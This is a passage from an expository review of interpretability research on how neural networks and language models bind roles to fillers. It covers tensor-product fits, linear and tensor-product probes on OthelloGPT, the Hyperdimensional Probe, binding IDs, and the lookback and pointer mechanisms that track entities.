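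They compared the results with a generous estimate of the accuracy of guessing. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used for the fit never had A first, C third or D fourth. Even without a common rule, the fit might place M, Q and W correctly and narrow the remaining letters to A, C and D. Those three letters can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. With n unseen letter-position pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

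Most networks clearly exceeded the baseline when several pairs were unseen. For lists of five nouns made up entirely of unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/120, or 0.8 percent. In trials with three language models, the fitted vectors reached 86 to 90 percent accuracy. The fitting used a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the role and filler vectors to zero, which makes memorising pairs harder. Without the penalty, accuracy in the same trials was 0.

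A control experiment suggests that the penalty does not create structure where there is none. McCoy and colleagues built one encoder that used a random tensor product and another that gave every pair its own random vector, then trained decoders to copy lists from each. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs it succeeded with the tensor product and failed completely with the separate vectors.

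The exceptions were the standard transformer that alternated letters, the first layer of some language models, and arithmetic in GPT-OSS. In the arithmetic trials, problems with two unseen pairs reached only 43 percent with the penalty and 8 percent without it, against a baseline of 50 percent. That baseline is slightly too low here, since swapping the factors of a product does not change the answer. The successful edits to arithmetic problems used pairs that the fit had seen, so they show that GPT-OSS uses information about each number and its position, but not that it combines the two by a general rule.

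### Objections and replies

The experimenter chooses the roles, and for GPT-OSS this took detailed knowledge of each task. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know *how* a network represents information, so they chose tasks where it is fairly clear *what* it has to represent. Roles can also be learned automatically, as they were for SCAN, but nobody has yet learned them this way for a large language model. The study also uses the same roles in every layer, which McCoy and colleagues admit is probably wrong. Since a rich scheme can fit a network that uses only part of it, they can say that suitable roles exist, but not exactly which ones each layer uses.

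A more serious limitation is that the test material follows templates. The arithmetic problems have only two forms, and the sentences come from small grammars with fixed word lists. The tests on unseen pairs are restricted further, to keep a word withheld from one grammatical role from appearing at the same position in another role, which could make the fit easier. A short program could solve every task perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of natural language are only partly systematic, and they leave those for future work. Only the older sentence encoders were tested on naturally occurring sentences, and there a bag of words was nearly good enough.

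A good fit does not show which vector symbolic architecture a network resembles or how the network computes its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to biologists who describe a finished feather without studying how feathers grow, and they do not claim that any network calculates a tensor product. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides part of the missing explanation by describing three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. Heads in early layers convert tokens into abstract variables based on the relations between the tokens, heads in middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and heads in later layers retrieve the token for the predicted variable. It remains to be shown whether heads like these build the sums that DISCOVER fits.

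### Are the networks symbolic?

McCoy and colleagues defend *limitivism*, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that neural networks approach symbol systems under ideal conditions but are only approximately symbolic in practice. They place their results between two older positions. *Eliminativists* hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, while *implementationalists* hold that a network can succeed at symbolic tasks only by implementing a symbol system.

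McCoy and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the period experiments. The decoder reconstructed 71 percent of sentences with varied grammar from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96 percent from the fitted vectors, even though it had never seen a fitted vector in training. They infer that the decoder had learned to rely on a role-filler structure that is noisy in the real vectors and clean in the fitted ones.

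This seems right about the decoder, but the comparison favours the equation. DISCOVER computes a fitted vector from all the sentence's words and their positions, whereas GPT-OSS may have lost some of the words by the time it reaches the period. What the decoder treats as noise may also be useful to GPT-OSS, whose task is to predict the next token, not to repeat the last sentence. McCoy and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that departures from exact symbols might help networks combine strict rules with the statistical side of language.

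They also cite the mean editing accuracy of 0.903 as a sign that GPT-OSS is not exactly symbolic. This is weaker evidence, because an edit can also fail if the experimenters chose slightly wrong roles or the fit was imperfect.

### Why new combinations still cause errors

If networks bind roles and fillers by a common rule, they should handle familiar words in new positions, but they often do not. In experiments by Kim and Linzen that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

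McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in their training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that learns one vector per word. Its vectors are known to approximately satisfy **king** − **man** + **woman** = **queen**. But word2vec is a table of vectors, and nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors. If *queen* had never occurred in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary, even if the other vectors had become systematic.

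The tests on unseen pairs are consistent with this explanation, because they withheld pairs when fitting the equation, not when training the network. They show that a network's vectors for combinations it was trained on follow a common rule, but they don't show how it handles new combinations. Fodor and McLaughlin demanded a theory that makes systematicity necessary, whereas on McCoy and colleagues' account, training may or may not produce it.

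## Reading bound pairs from activations with probes

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property of a network's input from the network's internal vectors, while the network stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one direction **w** for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score **w** · **h**, where **h** is the network's vector. A probe predicts structure from a vector, whereas the role-filler fits of McCoy and colleagues compute a vector from a known structure.

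If **h** is a sum of filler-role products, linear probes should work well. A direction built from a role's dual vector and a filler's dual vector gives a high score only when that filler occupies that role. Zhang and McCoy argue that this property of tensor products can explain why a range of interpretability methods succeed. The reverse inference, from a successful probe to a sum of filler-role products, is much weaker, because a linear probe also succeeds on a network that gives every filler-role pair its own unrelated vector.

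### Decoding and use

A powerful enough probe can itself learn any task, given enough training data and vectors that preserve the input (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, then trained the same probes on a control task that gave each word a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its success on the real labels reveals little about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language, since they give a word such as *love* one fixed label when it can be a noun or a verb. The control tasks still measure how much a probe can memorise.

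A network can also carry information that it doesn't need. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random position. Further edits suggested that the depth and distance directions help attention find the right bracket, so a removal test can miss a contribution when the network can compensate for its loss.

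Decodable information may also be a tiny part of a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that speaker identity can be decoded from the top layers of a speech recognition model, although it contributes very little to reconstructing those layers' vectors.

### The Othello board as a tensor product

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts. It receives only a list of moves, such as D3, and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier work found that linear probes can read the whole board from the model's vectors if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white.

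*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well one can predict each square's state from who last played there and when, without working out any flips. This gives 81 percent accuracy, against 46 percent for always guessing the most common state. A linear probe on OthelloGPT reaches 99 percent, so OthelloGPT must have computed the effects of flips rather than only copying the move list. A linear probe for black and white discs reaches only 74 percent, below the 81 percent from ignoring flips.

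The usual linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (current player, opponent and empty). Lee and colleagues replaced them with a vector **r**_s for each square, a vector **f**_c for each state (which they call a colour), and a linear map M that turns OthelloGPT's 512-entry vector **h** into a small table B, the binding matrix:

B = M(**h**), score(s, c) = **r**_sᵀ B **f**_c

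This is Smolensky's unbinding, with squares as roles and colours as fillers. With 52 entries per square vector and 2 per colour vector, the probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters. A probe with a separate direction for each of the 192 square-colour pairs has 192 × 512 = 98,304. Both probes are 99 percent accurate.

Lee and colleagues then edited the board inside OthelloGPT. To change a square from colour c to colour d, they computed **r**_s(**f**_d − **f**_c)ᵀ, mapped this change in B back to a change in **h**, and added it at the latest move in every layer. On 1,000 held-out positions, they compared the moves OthelloGPT then predicted as legal with those that were legal on the edited board. There were almost no errors, even when they changed several squares together. Because they tried a range of edit strengths for each position, the result shows only that a suitable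 edit exists, and one fixed strength may not always work. Edits with the ordinary linear probes worked equally well. OthelloGPT therefore uses the board information, but the edits give no reason to prefer the factored description.

### A new form for the same directions

Multiplying out the score shows how the two probes are related. If **m**_ab is the direction that M uses to compute the entry of B in row a and column b, then the score equals **w**_sc · **h**, with

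**w**_sc = Σ_a Σ_b r_sa f_cb **m**_ab

The tensor product probe is thus also a set of 192 directions, so it can read only what linear probes can read. Lee and colleagues computed these directions from the tensor product probe's weights and compared them with linear probes they had trained separately. The match was nearly perfect with 64 entries per square vector and still close with 56.

The near-perfect match at full size is due to the probe's flexibility, so it is not a finding about OthelloGPT. With 64 entries, each square can have its own axis, and the probe can give it any two directions. Two are enough to choose among three colours, because adding the same amount to all three scores changes no prediction. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the full-size probe as a reparameterization of the linear ones. The same holds for their 128-number version with separate row and column vectors,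 which allows exactly two numbers per square.

By the same argument, the compressed probe saves fewer parameters than it appears to. One of the three directions per square is redundant, so linear probes need only 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The compressed probe saves about 14 percent of that, rather than 42 percent of the raw count.

Compression imposes a constraint. One entry of the colour vectors roughly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other roughly separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. M supplies 52 directions for occupancy and 52 for ownership, and each square has to apply its own 52 weights to both sets. Unrelated directions would not be expected to fit this pattern.

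Lee and colleagues checked whether the 192 directions share a smaller space by comparing their probe with a truncated singular value decomposition. The decomposition gives the closest approximation to the linear probes that uses only k shared directions.

| Probe | Shared directions | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear probes | – | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52-entry square vectors | 104 | 56,582 | 99% |
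| Truncated linear probes, k = 80 | 80 | About 56,000 | 85% |
| Truncated linear probes, k = 120 | 120 | About 84,000 | 99% |

With equal numbers of parameters, the tensor product probe is clearly more accurate than the truncated probes. But it uses 104 shared directions, and the truncated probes match its accuracy with 120. Truncation also minimises the error in the directions themselves, while the tensor product probe was trained to predict the board. A low-rank probe trained on the same task would be a fairer comparison, and it might remove much of the difference in accuracy.

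In the most revealing baseline, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT with a random code. They gave each of the 192 square–colour pairs an independent random vector and represented a board as the sum of 64 of them, one per square. This code contains no separate square or colour vectors, yet a tensor product probe trained on it reached 99 percent accuracy. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that a network builds its pairs from shared square and colour vectors.

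The learned square vectors provide better evidence. About 60 percent of their nearest neighbours belong to squares that touch on the board. Lee and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in cosine between square vectors depends on the number of rows and columns between the squares. This share was 54 percent for OthelloGPT, 24 percent for the random code, and 3 percent for a probe trained on boards with independently random colours. Real boards alone therefore produce some of the geometry, because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, but OthelloGPT's vectors contribute the rest. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours.

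A stricter test would leave some square–colour pairs out of the fitting, as McCoy and colleagues did with letters and positions. The compressed probe could estimate a square's 52 weights from two of its colours and then predict the direction for the third, but this prediction would fail on the random code.

### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, train a network to translate a language model's vectors into the hypervectors of a designed VSA. Their main task is completing analogies such as *Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso*. They give each of 2,996 words and numbers a random vector of 4,096 signs and use MAP's binding to define the target

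**y** = sgn(**denmark** ∘ **krone** + **mexico** ∘ **peso**)

The language model reads the analogy without its last word. Bronzini and colleagues take the final token's vectors from the second half of the layers, group similar layers into five clusters, and add up the cluster averages. An encoder, a neural network with 55 to 71 million weights, learns to produce **y** from this sum. To read the answer, they multiply the encoder's output by **mexico** and compare the result with the codebook, accepting any word whose cosine with the result exceeds 0.1.

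The tests covered six models, from GPT-2 medium with 355 million weights to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. On average, the encoder's output had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the target and matched 93 percent of its signs. Scrambling the model's vectors lowered these figures only to 0.50 and 75 percent. The bundling rule probably explains why this baseline is so high. A sum of two sign vectors is zero in half of its entries, and if those zeros count as −1, the target is −1 in three quarters of its entries. A constant vector of −1s would then score the same 0.50 and 75 percent without any information about the analogy.

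Bronzini and colleagues tested the trained encoders on a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They compared the results with those from two other ways of reading activations. The *logit lens* applies a model's final word-prediction step to vectors from earlier layers. A *sparse autoencoder* learns, without labels, to rebuild each vector from a few features.

| Method | Trained on the correct answers? | Answers found, average of six models |
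|---|---|---|
| The model's own next word | No | 35% |
| Logit lens | No | 54% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 10 strongest features | No | 46% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 100 strongest features | No | 82% |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | Yes | 83% |

The second column matters more than the ranking because only the Hyperdimensional Probe learned from examples with the answers supplied, which gave it a large advantage. Bronzini and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary classifier trained to name the missing word from the same vectors. That comparison, using the same 2,996 concepts, would show whether the hypervectors improve the reading, though they argue that a probe without a VSA would require a fundamentally different approach.

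### What the encoder may have supplied

The test analogies use new wording but the same word pairs as the training data. An encoder that recognises *Mexico* and the topic of currency can therefore produce **mexico** ∘ **peso** from memory, even if the language model never represented the peso. In two controls run by Bronzini and colleagues, the probe found the answer in only 8 percent of cases with scrambled vectors and 10 percent when they unbound concepts unrelated to the input. But an encoder that had memorised every pair would also score low on both controls, because it would still need to recognise the input. Testing word pairs that never occurred in training would address this problem, as would a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, which assigns a random answer to each key.

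In about 2 percent of cases, the probe returned a word related to the key in a different way, such as a language instead of a capital. Bronzini and colleagues attribute these cases to memorised associations. The procedure for choosing which word to unbind compares each candidate's result with the correct answer. This may raise the scores slightly, but the chosen word was the expected one in 80 percent of cases.

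For some models, the logit lens provides independent evidence that the answer was present in the activations. Llama 4 Scout's top next-word prediction was correct only 8 percent of the time, mostly because it predicted a space. The Hyperdimensional Probe found the answer in 87 percent of cases, and the logit lens, which was not trained on the answers, found it in 77 percent. The probe's failures are harder to interpret. In mathematical analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found no concept about 90 percent of the time for the two models examined. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that such analogies are rare in training text, but the encoder could just as well have failed to learn how these models represent numbers.

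None of these scores directly shows whether the language model binds the words. The encoder's training target already contains **mexico** ∘ **peso**, so unbinding *Mexico* returns *peso* whenever the encoder reproduces its target. Even if the language model held the two words in separate directions, an encoder with tens of millions of weights could still bind them. The designers supplied the pair structure, and the language model supplies at least enough information to identify the words in the prompt.

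In their second experiment, Bronzini and colleagues encoded each question from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, as a bundle of its main words, with no binding. When Llama 3.1 answered wrongly, the extracted concepts' similarity to the question fell by 8.0 percent between the start and end of its answer, compared with 4.8 percent across all questions. They suggest that the model loses focus on the question, though question concepts and answer quality correlated only weakly (0.2). The main method translates in only one direction, so it cannot edit the model. A preliminary two-way version changed the language in which a model wrote, but that edit involved a single concept and, again, no pairs.

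### Roles for unfamiliar words

One way to find out whether a model uses a common rule for roles is to test a probe on new words. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tried this with three language models of 12 to 27 billion weights. Their sentences included active and passive forms, so that word order did not reveal who acted on whom. From the vector at the end of the sentence, a linear probe identified a given person as the agent or the patient (the one acted on) with 97.5 to 98.9 percent accuracy for familiar word pairs. When they trained the probe on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested it on driver/passenger, accuracy fell to 28 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the drop to the probing setup. When the probe instead used the vector at the token for the person concerned, accuracy on new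 pairs was 59 to 64 percent.

Such a failure does not rule out a tensor product. Suppose a model represents "the doctor treated the nurse" with **doctor** ⊗ **agent** + **nurse** ⊗ **patient**. Exchanging the two people changes the vector by

(**doctor** − **nurse**) ⊗ (**agent** − **patient**)

up to sign. For the other pair, the change is (**driver** − **passenger**) ⊗ (**agent** − **patient**). The dot product of these two changes contains the factor (**doctor** − **nurse**) · (**driver** − **passenger**), which is close to zero if the words are unrelated. A direction learned from doctors and nurses would then say nothing about drivers, although the model binds both pairs by exactly the same rule.

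Dawlah and colleagues note that reading a role from a tensor product requires multiplying entries of the vector together, which a linear probe cannot do. They tried a probe that uses such products, but report its results only for small parts of each vector. The formula that Lee and colleagues used for Othello is another option, because it multiplies the table B by both a filler vector and a role vector. If researchers used the language model's word vectors as the filler vectors, they could fit B and the role vectors on some nouns and then test the probe on other nouns.

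## How language models link entities in context

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can answer the question "Who loves pie?", which requires connecting *pie* with *Ann*. Binding each word to a general role such as *lover* or *loved* is not enough, because the sum of the bound pairs would be the same if Pete loved pie and Ann loved jam, as with the red square and blue circle. A VSA would have to bind each person to the food they love, or bind both to a vector for their clause.

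A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so *Ann* and *pie* can stay at their own positions instead of being combined in one vector, as long as something marks them as belonging together. Since 2023, several groups have looked for that mark by editing a model's vectors and checking whether its answers change as predicted.

### Tags that mark a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of the two lives in. They proposed that the model numbers the pairs and adds a tag for the number, called a *binding ID*, to the vectors of both members:

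```
at "Alice":  alice + b₁        at "France":    france + c₁
at "Bob":    bob + b₂          at "Thailand":  thailand + c₂
```

People and countries may have different tag vectors, but **b**₁ and **c**₁ stand for the same number. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag stands for the same number as his.

Most of the tests used LLaMA 30B. In one, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at *France* in every layer with those of the first country in another text, and kept all other vectors fixed. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand, as expected if the new vectors carried the same tag.

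A model that paired the first person with the first country would also pass this test. Feng and Steinhardt therefore altered the rotary position embeddings so that attention was computed as if the two people's vectors had swapped places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person it belonged to.

In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt exchanged only the tags. They subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 texts. The individual countries average out, leaving an estimate of **c**₂ − **c**₁. They added this estimate to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for people.

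| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

An answer is "correct" if it is consistent with the original text. Exchanging one set of tags reverses the answers, but exchanging both sets restores them because Alice and France then share tag 2.

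The tags also work outside the task that produced them. In texts with three pairs, removing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (one in three). Adding tags estimated from the same task raised it to 88 percent, and tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71 percent, but tags from a task with biographies raised it to only 47 percent. The edits worked better in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

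### A sum is not a product

A VSA would multiply each item by the tag instead of adding the tag to it. The difference becomes clear if we add the four vectors into one. With added tags, the total is

**alice** + **bob** + **france** + **thailand** + **b**₁ + **b**₂ + **c**₁ + **c**₂

which is the same whichever country each person lives in. With multiplied tags, the total is

(**alice** + **france**) ∘ **t**₁ + (**bob** + **thailand**) ∘ **t**₂

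and unbinding **t**₁ returns Alice and France together. Added tags preserve the pairs only while each item has a vector of its own.

Under addition, moving a person from the first pair to the second changes the vector by the same amount, **b**₂ − **b**₁, for everyone. Under multiplication, the same move changes Alice's vector by **alice** ∘ (**t**₂ − **t**₁), and Bob's in a different direction. Feng and Steinhardt reversed nearly every answer with a single averaged shift, as addition predicts.

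However, the result does not rule out an additional product. We can split each name's vector into a part **m** that all names share and an individual part. The product **m** ∘ **t**₁ is the same for every name, so it behaves exactly like an added tag, and averaging over many names would isolate it. Measuring whether the shift varies systematically from name to name could distinguish the two possibilities.

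We also cannot tell from the role-filler fits of McCoy and colleagues whether a model adds a tag to an item or multiplies the two. If we append a 1 to both the item and the tag vectors, their outer product contains the entries of each vector as well as the products of their entries. The matrix W can then discard those products and add the two vectors. An added tag is therefore a special case of a linearly transformed tensor product.

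### Order as the tag

The tag seems to record mainly the order of the pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that put seven objects in seven labelled boxes, beginning with "The coffee is in Box Z" and ending with the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They took the vectors for the box labels from 1,000 texts and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors lined up along one such direction in the order the boxes were introduced, whatever their labels. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia showed similar patterns.

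Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this line in equal steps. The seven boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one to six steps, the model's answers were *stone*, *map*, *map*, *string*, *watch* and *meat*. The model gave *map* twice and skipped *coat*, probably because the stretch of the line for each place in the order is not exactly one step long.

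Order here means a pair's place among the pairs, such as third, not its token position. If the model computes this order while reading and stores it in the vectors, changing the vectors' positions afterwards should have little effect, as Feng and Steinhardt found.

Random position vectors in a VSA are about equally unlike one another, whereas tags along a line resemble their neighbours. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that when they gave two pairs nearly the same tag in LLaMA 13B, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Tags further apart worked reliably, even if they were mixtures the model had not produced itself.

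Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages that state several facts about each person. In one example, "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" is followed by a statement that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, one direction in the activations encoded the number of the person and another encoded the number of the relation. The four cities therefore formed a grid, with Berlin at person 2, relation 2.

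Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by moving a city's vector to different points on it and asking questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The city scored highest when its vector lay in the correct cell, and its score fell smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing the vectors within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, but doing so in a random subspace had little or no effect.

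A grid adds its two coordinates, so different pairs of cities can have the same average position. Phoenix (1, 1) and Berlin (2, 2) average to (1.5, 1.5), as do Perm (1, 2) and Austin (2, 1). A tensor product would distinguish the two pairs by giving each combination of person and relation its own direction, but it would need more dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for the model because each city has its own token.

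Dai and colleagues used synthetic passages, some of which another language model had rewritten in a more natural style. On a dataset of real documents, they found the grid only when a passage resembled the examples they had used for fitting.

### Pointers and addresses

Matching tags explain how a model could find the right token, but not what it copies from there. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps with short stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and it should answer "unknown" if that character did not see it being filled.

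A *lookback* is a recurring pattern in which the model copies a piece of information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token that also holds the *payload*, the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. Attention computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. Because the two match, attention copies the payload to the later token.

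To answer a question about Carla's container, Llama 3 70B performs two lookbacks:

1. The vector at *coffee* holds the order numbers of Carla and her container as an address, with the drink's own order number as the payload. The question supplies matching pointers, so the last token receives "second drink".
2. "Second drink" becomes the pointer for another lookback, which retrieves the word *coffee*.

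Prakash and colleagues checked this by copying the last token's vector from a second story, in which Carla came first and filled her container with tea. When they copied it after layer 56, the first story's answer changed from *coffee* to *tea*. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became *beer*, which is wrong for both stories. In those layers, the vector contains "first drink" but not yet the drink's name, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

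This is strong evidence for an intermediate pointer, because copying a stored answer could not have produced *beer*. The evidence comes from two-character stories, with 80 cases per experiment, and the model had answered all of them correctly. Prakash and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. They also found a third lookback in stories that state whether one character can see the other, though its payload is less certain.

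The vector at *coffee* has to distinguish "second character" from "second container", which it does by holding the two numbers in different subspaces. In this small role-filler structure, the number is the filler and the kind of thing it counts is the role. The programs that Smolensky and colleagues compiled into transformers work in much the same way, storing bound variables in each vector and using attention to compare them.

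*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines what happens when the contents of boxes change after the model has read about them, but only for a single swap.

### Three ways to find the answer

Lookup by order works well for two or three pairs, but most texts mention more. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. A *positional* pointer gives the number of the group, such as "fourth". A *lexical* pointer gives the word in the question, so the model looks for whatever goes with *Tim*. A *reflexive* pointer refers directly to the answer's token.

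The model needs the reflexive pointer because it reads words in order. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at *Tim* cannot contain anything about *tea*, because the model computes that vector before it reaches *tea*. If the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for a name marked with *tea* would therefore fail. The model must first use *tea* to get a pointer to *Tim*, and then follow that pointer.

All three pointers normally lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts in which they lead to different words:

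| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual to the original, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. In the original, a positional pointer to the second group then gives *jam*, and a lexical pointer to "Ann" gives *ale*. A reflexive pointer to "pie" gives *pie*, because that word also occurs in the original. If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains *tea*.

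An answer of *pie* could also mean that the vector already contained the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the counterfactual to *cod*, which does not occur in the original. After the same edit, the model did not answer *cod*, so the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the original. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer *cod*.

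The main experiment covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and the 2-billion-weight Gemma and 7-billion-weight Qwen did all ten. When Gemma was given a list of 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the pointer indicated, as one would expect if neighbouring tags are similar.

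In the middle of the list, the other two pointers helped to pick out the right group. The reflexive pointer dominated when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical pointer dominated when it came last. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

### How the pointers combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in an equation for the score of group i:

Y_i = w_P × N(i; p, σ²) + w_L × [i = l] + w_R × [i = r]

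Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_L and w_R vary with the group's place in the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They fitted the equation to Gemma's answers after edits with every combination of p, l and r, which makes 8,000 combinations for 20 groups. They then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations left out of the fitting. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap:

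| Version of the equation | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional pointer only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional pointer only, on exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
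| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's claim of "95% agreement" comes from the average of 0.95, which measures how closely the probabilities match, not how often the equation predicts the right word. The average is from one model on one task, though Qwen showed similar trends.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a score of 0.95 for an account that uses all three pointers, compared with 0.44 for the earlier view that models use position alone. Allowing the positional pointer to be imprecise raises the average to about 0.76, which closes more than half of the gap. Adding the other two pointers closes the rest. The earlier view was therefore wrong about how precise the positional pointer is, as well as about how many mechanisms models use.

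The equation also leaves out some interactions. The lexical pointer has a stronger effect when its group is close to the positional pointer's group, and a weaker effect when its group is close to the reflexive pointer's.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer texts by inserting filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional pointer carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical pointer had weakened too. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

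### Matching inside attention heads

If pointers and addresses work by attention, their signals should appear in the dot products of queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for these signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using texts with nine objects in nine boxes. For each attention head, they averaged the outer product of query and key over cases where the box's order matched the question, and subtracted the average over cases where it did not. The remaining directions are those in which a match in order raises the attention score. They used a similar contrast for object identity.

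Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order or the identity part between the keys of two boxes moved some attention from the right box to the wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. Making the same swap in random subspaces had a negligible effect.

A dot product is a sum, so the score splits exactly into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In the example that Lee and colleagues analyse, part of the score remains unexplained. The method finds only features that the researcher already knows how to vary, so some of the remainder could come from a third pointer that it missed or from something unrelated to binding.

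### Heads that work with variables

Order and identity both refer to particular items in the text, but some tasks require a more abstract label. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete examples, the model correctly finished a third 95 percent of the time.

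The early *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within an example. At the third word, they attend to whichever earlier word is the same. The values they retrieve mainly encode that word's position in the example rather than its identity, so the output effectively means "same as the first" or "same as the second", which is the variable A or B. *Symbolic induction heads* then continue the pattern of variables, and *retrieval heads* fetch the matching word.

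To show that the early heads carry a variable, the researchers compared two prompts in which the same word ends an example but stands for A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' outputs between the prompts pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

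The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models reason better about some content than about other content of the same form. A VSA with a separate role vector would keep such information out of the variable.

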